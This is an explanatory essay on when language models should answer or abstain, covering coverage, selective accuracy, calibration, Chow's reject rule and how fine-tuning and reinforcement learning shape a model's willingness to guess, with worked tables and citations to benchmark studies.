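# Informativeness and correctness in language model answers, and how training sets the threshold for answering

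## Answering, abstaining and being wrong: the terms and the training stages

A language model produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. Developers train it further to work as an assistant, and much of that work is answering questions. The model is likely to be right on some questions and close to guessing on others, and when it is unsure it can either answer anyway or decline. Answering more often generally produces more right answers and more wrong ones, so it affects both informativeness, which is how much of what the user asked for a reply supplies, and how often the user gets something false.

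*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) presents SimpleQA, a test of 4,326 short factual questions built at OpenAI. One of the questions is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 men's World Cup. "Wout Weghorst" is the correct answer, and "Virgil van Dijk" is a wrong one. "I don't know the answer to that question" is an abstention, which means the model declines to answer because it is unsure.

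A model that never abstains will name a player every time. This is ideal when it has learned the fact. When it hasn't, the user gets a name that looks just like a right answer, and so must either check every answer or trust them all. Abstaining whenever the model is not certain is no better. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026) point out in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* that this trivially brings errors to zero but makes the model practically useless.

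### Counting the outcomes

Suppose one model faces 100 questions under four different policies. Made to answer all of them, it gets 50 right. The counts are invented.

| Policy | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Overall accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 50 | 50 | 0 | 100% | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Answer when fairly sure | 40 | 10 | 50 | 50% | 80% | 40% | 17% |
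| Answer when nearly certain | 10 | 0 | 90 | 10% | 100% | 10% | 0% |
| Withhold half the answers at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 33% |

Coverage is the share of questions the model answers. Selective accuracy is the share of those answers that are correct. Overall accuracy is the share of all 100 questions answered correctly, so an abstention counts as a failure. The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly, which is 10 out of 60 in the second row. It measures how often the model gives a wrong answer instead of abstaining when it lacks the right one.

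The first three rows differ only in the confidence threshold. The model answers when its probability of being correct is above this threshold and abstains when it is below. Each threshold produces an operating point, which is a pair of values for coverage and selective accuracy. Going from the first row to the second removes 40 wrong answers and loses 10 right ones. Going from the second to the third removes the last 10 wrong answers but loses 30 right ones, a much worse tradeoff. Abstaining on a question the model would have answered correctly is called over-abstention, and the third policy does this 40 times.

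Published hallucination rates use different denominators. The table follows Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) in *AA-Omniscience*, a knowledge test from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis, except that they also include partially correct answers in the denominator. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) divides by all questions. It reports that on SimpleQA the older model o4-mini answered 75% of questions wrongly and abstained on 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini answered 26% wrongly and abstained on 52%. Dividing the wrong answers by the questions each model did not answer correctly gives hallucination rates of about 99% and 33%. Dividing by the questions each model attempted gives about 76% and 54%. The newer model has the lower rate in every case, but the size of the gap depends heavily on the denominator. The older model answered slightly more of all the questions correctly,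 24% to 22%.

Any single score assigns a value to abstaining, usually implicitly. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) spell this out in *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain*. Overall accuracy counts an abstention as a wrong answer, a hallucination rate taken over all questions counts it as a correct one, and accuracy minus that rate puts it midway between the two. In their example, one model answers 5% of questions and gets 99% of those right, while another answers 80% and gets 90% right. The first has the lower hallucination rate (0.05% against 8%) and the second has the higher accuracy (72% against 4.95%), but neither measure shows which model is better at choosing when to abstain. The second might also reach 99% if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about. They propose comparing models at equal coverage, meaning the same share of questions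 answered.

The table's last row shows why they insist on this. Withholding answers by coin flip cuts the hallucination rate from 100% to 33%, but selective accuracy stays at 50% because the coin flip doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Comparing it with the second row, which has the same coverage, shows how bad the coin flip is.

Wei and colleagues suggest another kind of score, which gives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an abstention, and subtracts an error penalty (λ) for a wrong answer. This at least makes the value judgement explicit. The first policy scores best with no penalty and the third scores best with a penalty of 9, so λ and the threshold should be chosen together.

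The second policy differs from the coin flip in the quality of the model's confidence, which has two parts. One is calibration, the agreement between confidence and how often the model is right. OpenAI's *Introducing SimpleQA* (2024) describes a perfectly calibrated model as one that is right on 75% of the questions where it states a confidence of 75%. The models OpenAI tested that year consistently overstated their confidence. The other part is discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. Yona and colleagues give the example of a model that attaches a confidence of 0.6 to every answer and is right 60% of the time. This model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence can't be used to decide when to abstain because it is the same for every answer. Even with fairly typical discrimination, a well-calibrated model in their simulation had to discard 52% of its valid answers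 to cut its error rate from 25% to 5%.

### Precision, recall and where the analogy slips

Document search has a similar trade-off between precision and recall. *Experiments with Three Approaches to Recognizing Lexical Entailment* (2014) gives the standard definition of precision as the probability that a document is relevant if the system labels it relevant. Recall is the probability that the system labels a document relevant if it truly is. Raising one tends to lower the other.

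Selective accuracy corresponds well to precision, with "answered" in place of "called relevant" and "correct" in place of "relevant". Recall is harder to apply because someone has to list the questions this particular model could have answered. A test doesn't come with such a list, whereas the relevant documents exist before anyone runs a search. If the list contains all 100 questions, because each has an answer, recall is the same as overall accuracy, and the second policy scores 40%. If it contains only the 50 questions the model gets right when made to answer, the same policy scores 80%. The shorter list isolates caution, which the longer one mixes with ignorance, but it requires a second run in which the model isn't allowed to abstain, and it counts lucky guesses in that run as knowledge.

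Wei and colleagues accordingly describe their two measures, overall correct and correct given attempted, as "similar to (but not exactly the same as)" recall and precision. They combine the two in an F-score, the harmonic mean, which would give the first three policies 50, 53 and 18. That ranking is reasonable for many purposes, but the F-score also includes an unstated penalty for errors.

### TruthfulQA's two scores

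*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), an influential early test, measured truthfulness and informativeness separately. It used 817 questions that invite popular misconceptions, such as what happens if you smash a mirror, and people judged each reply on both measures. A reply is truthful if it avoids asserting a false statement, and informative if it reduces the uncertainty the question raises.

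"I have no comment" asserts nothing, so its truth score is 1.0, and a model that gave this reply to every question would be perfectly truthful. If the question has an answer, the reply scores 0.1 for informativeness, which the headline figures round down to zero because it is below 0.5. If nobody can answer the question, such as who won the 2032 presidential election, the reply gets full marks for informativeness.

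Lin and colleagues call their two scores loosely analogous to precision and recall. The analogy is loose because a false answer can be fully informative. Under the rater instructions in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), which used the same test, relevant information counts "even if the information is false". For short questions, then, informativeness is closer to coverage than to recall, and truthfulness is the share of questions on which the model avoids a wrong answer. The second policy in the table would be 90% truthful and 50% informative.

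Either score alone is misleading. With an ordinary question-answering prompt, the largest version of OpenAI's GPT-3 was truthful on 20.4% of questions and informative on 97.6%. Lin and colleagues then tried a prompt that told it to avoid common myths and to reply "I have no comment" unless completely certain. Truthfulness rose to 58.1%, but informativeness fell to 63.3%. The share of replies that were both true and informative rose only from 18.2% to 21.4%, so most of the apparent gain in truthfulness came from declining to answer. UnifiedQA, a tiny model, matched the 58% truthfulness score but gave true and informative replies only 8% of the time. The human participant was truthful on 94% of questions and both truthful and informative on 87%.

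### Abstention, refusal and hedging

Much of the literature uses "abstention" more broadly. The survey *Know Your Limits* (Wen, Yao and colleagues, 2024) defines it as any refusal to answer, including expressions of uncertainty and refusals on grounds of harm. This suits a survey, but it groups together behaviours with different causes and remedies.

Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, separate the causes of abstention with pairs of questions that differ only in the phrase that determines whether the model should answer. "Who wrote the novel Pride and Prejudice?" has an answer the model should have learned, but if the title is replaced with the fictional "Starlight Reverie", the model ought to say it does not know. They classify a request for a tutorial on picking a front-door lock as calling for a safety refusal. The model declines because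 the content is harmful, so more knowledge would not change the decision, and it may already be able to explain the subject well. Asking when the film *Casino Royale* came out, without the year that identifies the version, is ambiguous, and the useful reply is probably to ask which version the user means.

The behaviours are distinct in concept but overlap inside the models. For each cause of declining, Itai and colleagues averaged a model's internal activations over 64 questions that call for declining and subtracted the average for matched questions that do not. The result is a direction in the model's internal space. Adding it to the activations in the middle layers of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, made the model decline more, and subtracting it made the model decline less. A direction computed for one cause also shifted behaviour on the others. This evidence comes from small models and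 from interventions on activations, not training, but it gives some reason to suspect that training a model to refuse harmful requests could also change how often it says "I don't know".

A hedge is an answer given with words of doubt, such as "I think it is Weghorst". It counts as answering because it commits to a name. SimpleQA's grader marks "Wout Weghorst and I think van Dijk scored, but I am not totally sure" as incorrect. In TruthfulQA, a hedged falsehood gets a truth score of 0.2 and a flat one gets 0, but both fall below the 0.5 cut-off and count as false. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), a set of factuality tests, uses "hedging rate" differently, to mean the share of questions a model did not attempt. GPT-5 mini's rate of 67.6% on one of those tests therefore describes abstentions, not doubtful answers.

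Yona and colleagues define a hallucination as a confident error, so a wrong answer that expresses suitable doubt is not one. Hedging is central to their proposal because it gives the model an alternative to abstaining or guessing confidently. They add that hedging every answer equally gives the user no information. The proposal is attractive, but redefining hallucination lowers the hallucination rate without making any answer more accurate, and the proposal's practical value depends on what people do with the hedges.

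### How training shapes the choice

Developers usually train an assistant in several stages, and each can move the threshold.

Pretraining comes first and supplies most of the model's knowledge. The model processes huge amounts of text and adjusts its parameters to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The text is not labeled as true or false. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, give the example of a sentence that begins "Adam Tauman Kalai was born on". A date is the natural continuation, so a model that has only been pretrained will tend to supply one whether or not the birthday appeared in its training data.

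Supervised fine-tuning continues the same kind of prediction on a much smaller set of example conversations, which show the model how an assistant replies. If the examples contain abstentions, the model learns to produce them. Wen and colleagues describe work in which researchers replaced a model's wrong or uncertain answers with "I don't know" and trained on the result. This increases abstention, but several groups found that it also made models decline questions they could have answered. Suitable examples are hard to choose because they should teach a model to abstain only on facts it lacks, and those facts differ between models.

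Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces fixed examples with people's judgements about which of two replies is better. Developers use these judgements to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores replies. The scores are meant to predict what people prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization (DPO), learn from the comparisons without a separate reward model. In either case, nobody has to specify how much to penalise a wrong answer or an abstention. The penalties are implicit in thousands of choices, including those of raters who could not tell that an answer was false. Wen and colleagues report that preference training can reduce over-abstention, but can also cause it if the preference data favours declining to answer.

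The last kind of training uses verifiable rewards. A program, rather than a person, checks the reply against a reference answer or runs the code the model wrote, then computes the reward from the result. This suits mathematics, programming and short factual questions, where answers are easy to check. Developers set the reward for abstaining explicitly. In the accuracy training that Zhang and colleagues describe, a correct answer receives +1 and anything else receives −1. They optimise this reward with GRPO, which reinforces sampled replies that score above their group's average. "I don't know" receives the same reward as the wrong answer "Virgil van Dijk", so even a guess that is very unlikely to be right has a higher expected reward than admitting ignorance. Zhang and colleagues accept this because they use a separate confidence estimator to withhold doubtful answers afterwards. Without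 such a filter, the same reward trains a model to guess when it doesn't know the answer.

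## When answering is worth the risk of error

A guess is worth making if it scores more on average than saying nothing. How likely it has to be right depends on the penalty for a wrong answer, so every penalty implies a confidence threshold.

Take the score with an error penalty, in which a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses λ. Let q be the probability that the model's answer is correct. If the model answers, it earns 1 with probability q and loses λ with probability 1 − q, so its expected score is

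q − λ(1 − q)

Abstaining earns 0, so the model should answer whenever this expression is positive, which happens when

q > λ / (1 + λ)

*Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) gives the same derivation for language models. The table shows the threshold for four penalties and the model's expected score for giving an answer with a 70% chance of being right.

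| Error penalty (λ) | Threshold | Expected score of an answer at q = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.7 |
| 1 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −0.2 |
| 9 | 0.9 | −2.0 |

With a penalty of 9, one wrong answer cancels nine right ones, so the model has to be 90% sure.

The threshold applies to each answer separately. Every answer that passes has a q above the threshold, so selective accuracy is at least as high as the threshold and usually higher, as He and colleagues point out. Aiming for an average accuracy of 90% is looser than setting a 90% threshold, because it allows some answers that are not worth giving as long as surer answers raise the average.

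A fixed threshold already accounts for how hard each question is, because the model is less likely to be right on a hard question and so abstains more often. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) disagree in *TIAR*. They show that rewards of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer set the threshold at 0.5 for every question, and they say this treats all questions as equally difficult. They derive a different reward for abstaining, 1 − 2q, where q is the probability that the model's answer is correct, but this leaves the threshold at 0.5 too. The average reward for answering is 2q − 1, which is greater than 1 − 2q exactly when q is above 0.5. The new reward doubles the gap between the better choice and the worse one, which may help training, but the threshold should move only if the consequences of answering or abstaining change.

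### Chow's reject rule

The rule is much older than language models. C. K. Chow, a researcher at IBM, studied machines that recognise patterns such as printed characters. A machine could either name a character or reject it, and rejected characters were rescanned or sent to a human inspector. In 1957, Chow derived the best rule for when to reject, then worked out its consequences in *On Optimum Recognition Error and Reject Tradeoff* (1970), which Agrawala (1977) reprinted in *Machine Recognition of Patterns*.

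Chow's machine rejects a character when the chance that its best guess is wrong exceeds a number t. This number is the extra loss from rejecting rather than answering correctly, divided by the extra loss from answering wrongly rather than correctly. With the scores used above, t is 1/(1 + λ), which is the same threshold expressed as a chance of being wrong instead of right. For any given error rate, no other rule rejects fewer characters.

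Chow also proved that t is the rate at which rejections remove errors. At a confidence threshold of 0.5, half of the answers at the threshold are wrong, so withholding two of them removes one error and loses one correct answer. At a threshold of 0.9, removing one error means withholding ten such answers, nine of them correct. The higher the threshold, the more correct answers the model loses for each error it removes.

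The rule only requires the model to determine which side of the threshold the probability is on. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if the threshold is 0.8, it makes no difference whether the probability is above 0.88 or above 0.96.

Chow assumed that the designer knows all the relevant probabilities. El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, studied what a system can guarantee when it has to learn from a limited number of examples. They adopted the name "selective classification" for classifying with the option to abstain. If there are finitely many candidate rules and one of them is perfectly correct, a system can avoid all errors by answering only when all the candidates that fit its training examples agree, and it abstains less as it sees more examples. For infinitely many candidates,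 they construct a case in which any system that guarantees zero errors has to abstain on everything. Their setting is much simpler than a language model's, but the result gives some reason to be wary of demanding no errors at all.

Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017) applied the idea to deep neural networks in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*. They doubted that people can sensibly quantify how much worse a wrong answer is than no answer, and gave the example of an autopilot deciding whether to hand control back to the driver. In their method, the user instead chooses an acceptable error rate. An algorithm then sorts labelled examples by the network's confidence and searches for a threshold that keeps the error rate below that level with high probability.

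On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, the network got about 6.5% of images wrong when it answered every time. With a target error rate of 5%, it answered for 96% of the test images. It answered for 85% with a target of 2%, and for 79% with a target of 1%.

Choosing a target error rate implies a judgment about how bad an error is relative to how good a correct answer is. Lowering the target from 2% to 1% removed about one wrong answer for every ten right answers lost. That trade is worthwhile only if an error is at least ten times as bad as a correct answer is good, so a user who picks the 1% target has implicitly chosen a λ of about 10 or more.

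### The curve of selective accuracy against coverage

A curve of selective accuracy against coverage shows every combination of the two that a model can reach by changing its threshold. *Calibration and Conformal Prediction for Medical Question Answering in Arabic and English* (2026) reports such a curve for an open Qwen model. The experiment ranked medical questions by the gap between the model's two most probable answers, then kept only those on which the model was most confident.

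| Coverage | Selective accuracy, English | Selective accuracy, Arabic |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 56.1% | 43.0% |
| 80% | 61.4% | 46.3% |
| 60% | 69.2% | 50.7% |
| 40% | 78.3% | 55.7% |
| 20% | 90.2% | 64.6% |

The error penalty λ determines which of these points is best. In English, the model scores highest by answering everything if λ is 0.25, and by answering about 60% of questions if λ is 1. If λ is 9, the best listed point is 20% coverage, where the model barely breaks even. In Arabic, every listed point scores worse than abstaining on everything if λ is 9. The two tests contain different questions, so the language may not explain the whole difference.

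Changing the threshold only moves the model along its curve. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (Rabanser and Papernot, 2025) measures how much better a model's curve could be by comparing it with that of an ideal system, which gives all its correct answers before any wrong ones. If a model gets a fraction *p* of all questions right, perfect ordering would give 100% accuracy until coverage reaches *p*, and *p* divided by coverage after that. At 60% coverage, the English model was right on 69.2% of its answers, compared with the 93.5% that perfect ordering would have given.

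The two main ways to raise the curve are more knowledge and better discrimination. More knowledge raises the accuracy at full coverage, and with it the ideal curve. Better discrimination raises the rest of the curve without changing the accuracy at full coverage, because more of the wrong answers get low confidence scores and are withheld first. On ImageNet, a larger set of photographs, Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two confidence scores on the same network, which isolates the effect of discrimination. At 60% coverage, the network was wrong on 10% of its answers when they ranked images by its highest output probability, and on more than 20% when they ranked them by how much its output varied as they switched off random parts of the network. Since the network had the same knowledge in both cases, the whole difference came from the choice of which answers to withhold.

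Yona and colleagues argue that language models have improved on factual questions mostly by gaining knowledge, and they suspect that there may be a basic limit on how well models can tell the questions they can answer from those they can't. If this is right, newer models will give fewer wrong answers mainly because they can answer more questions, and they won't necessarily be much better at recognising the ones they still can't answer.

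### Why calibration and discrimination differ

Suppose a model is right only 70% of the time when its confidence is 0.9. A developer can fix this by relabelling 0.9 as 0.7 and adjusting the other values in the same way. The model is now better calibrated, but it still ranks questions by confidence in the same order. If it answers only the 40% of questions it is most confident about, it answers the same ones as before and makes the same mistakes.

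Rabanser and Papernot prove that recalibration leaves the curve unchanged if it keeps the answers in the same order of confidence. Temperature scaling, the most common method, can change the order slightly, but in their image experiments it greatly improved calibration and barely changed the curve. Averaging five independently trained networks improved the curve most because it reorders the answers. Since the curve depends only on this order, measures based on the area under such a curve contain no information about calibration, as *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) notes.

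Calibration and the ability to detect likely errors can move in opposite directions. *Chinese Decision* (2026) compares three sizes of a language model built for making decisions. The largest had a higher calibration error, but it was the best of the three at identifying its own likely mistakes.

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) show both effects in one experiment in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* They had Qwen3-14B, an open model, answer 2,000 trivia questions and then judge whether each answer was true. They released an answer only if the resulting confidence was above a threshold, which they set at 0.65 and then at 0.85. They did this with the raw confidence, with a recalibrated version, and with a separate selector they trained to predict which answers were correct. The results below combine the two thresholds.

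| Confidence used | Chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one | Coverage | Share of answers that were wrong | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw | 0.779 | 71.0% | 35.7% | −0.075 |
| Recalibrated | 0.779 | 20.2% | 23.0% | 0.024 |
| Trained selector, recalibrated | 0.852 | 30.9% | 14.5% | 0.042 |

This score rescales the one at the start of this section, with λ set to match each threshold. Recalibrating didn't improve the ranking, but it turned a loss into a small gain. The raw confidence was far too high, so the model had answered many questions that weren't worth the risk, and the correction moved it to a better point on the same curve. The selector changed the curve, so it could answer more questions and get fewer of them wrong. The difference was largest at the threshold of 0.85, where the recalibrated model answered only two of 2,000 questions. The selector released answers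 to 21% of the questions, and 11% of those answers were wrong.

Calibration matters whenever the threshold is derived from penalties, because the rule compares q with a specific number. It does not affect how good the model's answers can be at a given coverage.

### One threshold for two settings

Suppose the same model is used for a pub quiz, where the penalty for a wrong answer is small (λ = 0.25), and for drug dosing, where it is large (λ = 9). In each setting, the model gets four questions, and its confidence in its answers is 0.95, 0.7, 0.4 and 0.1. The invented example below gives the expected score for answering each question.

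| Confidence | Quiz (λ = 0.25) | Drug dosing (λ = 9) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 0.9375 | 0.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.625 | −2 |
| 0.4 | 0.25 | −5 |
| 0.1 | −0.125 | −8 |

The right threshold is 0.2 for the quiz and 0.9 for dosing. With separate thresholds, the model answers three quiz questions and one dosing question, and earns 1.8125 + 0.5 = 2.3125.

A shared threshold of 0.5 earns only 0.0625, because the model answers the first two questions in both settings and the loss on the dosing answer at 0.7 cancels nearly all its other gains. A shared threshold of 0.9 earns 1.4375, the most that any single threshold can, but the model still withholds two useful quiz answers worth 0.875 together.

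No single threshold works for both settings, because a model with 0.7 confidence in its answer should give it in the quiz but not in dosing.

Which setting suffers depends partly on how common each one is. The calculation above assumed equal numbers of quiz and dosing questions. If quiz questions are more than 3.2 times as common, the best shared threshold falls below 0.7, and the model starts giving the dosing answer that loses 2. If they are more than 20 times as common, the threshold falls below 0.4. A developer who tunes for the average score would then release a model that earns 1.8125 on each set of quiz questions and loses 6.5 on each set of dosing questions, and the average would look fine because dosing questions are rare.

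The loss from sharing a threshold comes entirely from questions where the model's confidence falls between the two thresholds. A model that could tell perfectly which of its answers were right would always have a confidence of 0 or 1, so one threshold would suit every setting. Better discrimination between right and wrong answers therefore reduces this loss and also improves the answers in each setting.

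He et al. describe a fixed training penalty as a single operating point, so a model trained with one generally has to be retrained or replaced when errors become more or less serious. They set out to train a model that can instead take its threshold for answering from the prompt.

### When the assumptions fail

The rule assumes that q is the true probability of being right. Models only have estimates of q, and overconfidence does the most damage where errors are serious. If a model is 0.95 confident in answers that are right 80% of the time, each answer scores 0.75 on average in the quiz but -1 in dosing.

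Calibration can also fail to carry over to new questions. Terven and colleagues applied their selector, unchanged, to a second set of factual questions, NQ-Open. At a threshold of 0.65, no more than 35% of its answers should have been wrong, but 46% were. Over both thresholds, it scored slightly below zero, the score for abstaining on everything. Their automatic marking had rejected some valid answers, but the score was still just below zero after they corrected the ones they found in a partial human review. Rabanser and Papernot saw a similar problem with medical images, where the curve fell further below the ideal when the test images came from a different hospital system.

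When a model's probability estimates are wrong, a single threshold may not be best even if all errors are equally serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule then fails to give the best trade-off between errors and rejections, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes of data. By the same logic, a model that is overconfident about medicine but not about geography should probably have a higher threshold for medicine, even if the stakes are the same.

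The rule also assumes that someone can specify the penalties, and the scoring used here gives no penalty for abstaining. That is reasonable if the user can easily look the answer up or ask an expert. In an emergency with nobody else to ask, not answering can also do harm, so a high-stakes subject doesn't automatically call for a very high threshold. If abstaining carries a penalty of a, the threshold becomes (λ − a)/(1 + λ). With λ = 9, raising a from 0 to 1 lowers the threshold from 0.9 to 0.8.

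The model can also hedge instead of answering plainly or abstaining. Suppose that in drug dosing a hedged answer earns 0.5 when it is right, because a nurse has to spend time checking it, and loses only 1 when it is wrong, because the check usually catches the mistake. The model should then abstain when its probability of being right is below about 0.67, hedge between 0.67 and 0.94, and answer plainly above that. The dosing answer at 0.7, which lost 2 on average as a plain answer, earns 0.05 on average when hedged.

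A hedge that gives a specific probability could do more, because users can apply their own thresholds to it. The model could attach its confidence to all eight answers without being given the error penalty for either setting. The quiz player would use anything above 0.2 and the nurse anything above 0.9, and together they would score the full 2.3125. The stated probabilities have to be calibrated, since the nurse couldn't tell from a correct ranking alone which answers are above 0.9. People also have to act on the numbers. If the nurse ignores the hedge and uses the answer at 0.7, that answer's expected score is back to −2.

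## Why imitation and accuracy scoring teach models to guess

A developer who knows the error penalty can work out the right threshold, but much of a model's training has no explicit penalty. The model learns to answer by imitating example replies, and developers then judge it largely by how many test questions it gets right, both of which can make it guess.

### The case against pure imitation

John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, explained the problem with imitation in a lecture at Berkeley in April 2023. According to the news site The Decoder, he described a pretrained model as containing a kind of graph of facts, and fine-tuning as learning a function that turns those facts into replies. Suppose a user in an example conversation asks for the genre of *Star Wars*, and the answer is "Sci-Fi". If that fact is already in the graph, the model learns only to output the stored fact.

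Suppose the training example asks for the name of the spin-off film about Han Solo, and the pretraining text never mentioned the film. The answer, "Solo", is correct, but the model has no stored fact to base it on. It can instead learn to produce a plausible name, and do the same for other questions.

The wrong examples can also teach a model to withhold information. If the model has stored the title but the example reply is "I don't know", it learns to abstain on a question it could have answered. The people who write the examples usually can't tell what the model has stored, so they can't avoid either mistake. Schulman expected the same problem when a larger model writes the examples for a smaller one.

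His remedy was to have models imitate a few examples of expressing doubt, then use reinforcement learning on their own answers to teach them when to express it. This can work because models seem able to estimate whether they know the answer to a simple question. One obstacle he saw was that OpenAI's reward model predicted which of two replies was better but gave no useful signal of how much better, and the right threshold for answering depends on the size of that difference.

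The computer scientist Yoav Goldberg wrote up the argument the same month in *Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2023). He limits it to questions that a model has to answer from its own knowledge, which excludes summarising a supplied text or writing fiction. When a model trains on an answer it doesn't know, it may memorise that question and answer. This does little harm but is not much use, since developers want the training to carry over to new questions. If the training does carry over, the model learns to make up answers when it doesn't know them.

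Reinforcement learning should correct this because invented answers are usually wrong and so score badly. But Goldberg points out that it can only strengthen replies the model already produces, so it cannot teach abstention to a model that never says "I don't know". He suggests starting with supervised examples of abstention, then giving high rewards for correct answers, fairly low ones for abstentions and strongly negative ones for errors. He warns that this is hard to get right and that the model may learn to abstain too often.

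The argument also applies to developers who fine-tune an open model on ChatGPT's answers, because the two models have learned different facts. Fine-tuning teaches the open model to make up answers when ChatGPT's answers rely on facts the open model lacks, and to withhold answers it could have given correctly when ChatGPT abstained. This would happen even if ChatGPT abstained exactly when it lacked the answer.

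Readers who commented on Goldberg's post raised two good objections. One was that fine-tuning normally changes all of a model's weights, so it could add the missing fact to the graph, much as pretraining does. The other was that in OpenAI's results for InstructGPT, an early assistant that Schulman worked on, the version trained only on demonstrations hallucinated less than both the pretrained model and the versions trained further with human feedback. Another reader replied that this held only for the largest model and by a small margin.

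### Fine-tuning on unknown facts

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested whether fine-tuning a model on new facts does any harm. They used the pretrained version of PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, and short questions about people, places and organisations. To find out what the model already knew, they asked it each question with ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and collected 17 answers for each set. They counted a fact as unknown if all 170 answers were wrong, which was the case for 36% of the questions.

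They then fine-tuned the model on datasets of equal size with different proportions of unknown facts. They measured accuracy on new questions twice, first when accuracy on a separate development set peaked, usually after 5 to 10 passes through the data, and again after 50 passes, when the model could reproduce every training answer.

The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. At the early peak it had learned few of them, and removing them from the training data made almost no difference, but they reduced accuracy with further training. A model trained only on unknown facts fell from 37.5% accuracy at the early peak to 25.8% after 50 passes, and from 95.6% to 55.8% on questions that the pretrained model had reliably answered correctly. This largely answers the objection about weights, since the model eventually stored the new facts but got worse at recalling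 the old ones.

A linear formula predicted test accuracy well across all the runs. Learning a dataset of only unknown facts lowered accuracy by about 8 percentage points, and learning one of only known facts raised it by about 7. Learning unknown facts also lowered accuracy on types of question absent from the training data, but by only 3 points.

Training on facts that the model got right under some prompts but not others gave 43.6% accuracy at the early peak, against 40.5% for training on the facts it knew most securely. Most of the difference came from test questions about such half-known facts, where accuracy was 70% rather than 60%. A developer who trains only on the most securely known facts therefore also loses some correct answers.

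Falling accuracy, however, isn't direct evidence for Schulman's claim, which was about willingness to guess. The models in these runs answered every question throughout, so their coverage could not rise. Their accuracy may have fallen because they forgot things. *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) reports the same pattern and calls it factual forgetting. Accuracy on held-out questions peaked at 93% within the first two passes, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned new facts. Without the new facts, accuracy stayed level.

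Some evidence suggests that more than forgetting is involved. *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (2025) describes work that found newly learned answers become much more probable even in unrelated contexts. This looks like a model overusing what it has just learned, which isn't quite the general habit of making things up that Schulman described.

Gekhman and colleagues came closer to the threshold question by replacing the answer to every unknown training example with "I don't know". The table shows the results for a dataset that was half known and half unknown. The overall figures are calculated from their coverage and selective accuracy.

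| Reply given for unknown facts | Training | Coverage | Selective accuracy | Correct, of all questions | Wrong, of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | Early peak | 100% | 43.0% | 43.0% | 57.0% |
| Correct answer | 50 passes | 100% | 38.8% | 38.8% | 61.2% |
| "I don't know" | Early peak | 58.7% | 61.8% | 36.3% | 22.4% |
| "I don't know" | 50 passes | 55.6% | 61.8% | 34.4% | 21.2% |

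At the early peak, the new labels removed about five wrong answers for each correct one they lost. That is worthwhile if the penalty for a wrong answer is at least a fifth of the reward for a correct one. Selective accuracy also stopped falling with longer training, presumably because the model had no new facts left to learn. These results come from a single model answering short questions, but others have taken the finding seriously. Gekhman and colleagues report that the developers of Llama 3 kept its instruction-tuning examples in line with what the model had learned in pretraining.

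### What a model does when a question is unfamiliar

*Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, by Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024), is probably the most direct test of Schulman's claim. They propose that a model can't learn the individual answers to unfamiliar training questions very well, but can still reduce its training loss by learning what kind of reply those questions tend to have. The model then gives that kind of reply whenever a new question is unfamiliar, which they call an intelligent "blind guess".

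They first tested this on multiple-choice questions with Llama 2 7B, a small open model. In one version of the training data, the correct answers to unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, they were split evenly between B and C. Both of the resulting models favoured the right letter on familiar test questions. As the questions became less familiar, the first model moved towards an even spread over all four letters, and the second towards an even split between B and C.

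Kang and colleagues trained three versions of the model on trivia questions. They trained the first on the correct answer to every question, and it gave more wrong answers as the test questions became less familiar. They trained the second to reply "I don't know" to the unfamiliar questions, and it abstained more often as the test questions became less familiar. They trained the third on the same number of "I don't know" replies, assigned to questions at random, and it abstained about as often on familiar questions as on unfamiliar ones.

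The third version is like a model whose demonstrators can't tell which questions it can answer correctly. It has learned how often to abstain but not when, so it behaves much like the coin-flip policy in the first section. This is good support for Schulman's account of imitation. The second version shows that imitation can teach a useful boundary if someone first checks which questions the model can answer correctly. Goldberg's conclusion that developers "must use RL" is therefore too strong, at least for short questions with known answers. But the check takes a lot of compute, and Gekhman and colleagues needed more than 15 million model runs to sort their dataset.

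Reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee a good boundary between answering and abstaining either. Kang and colleagues trained models with two reward schemes that gave +2 for a correct answer and −3 for a wrong one. The schemes differed only in the reward for abstaining, which was −3 in one and 0 in the other. As questions became unfamiliar, the models penalized for abstaining increasingly guessed at random, while the others increasingly abstained.

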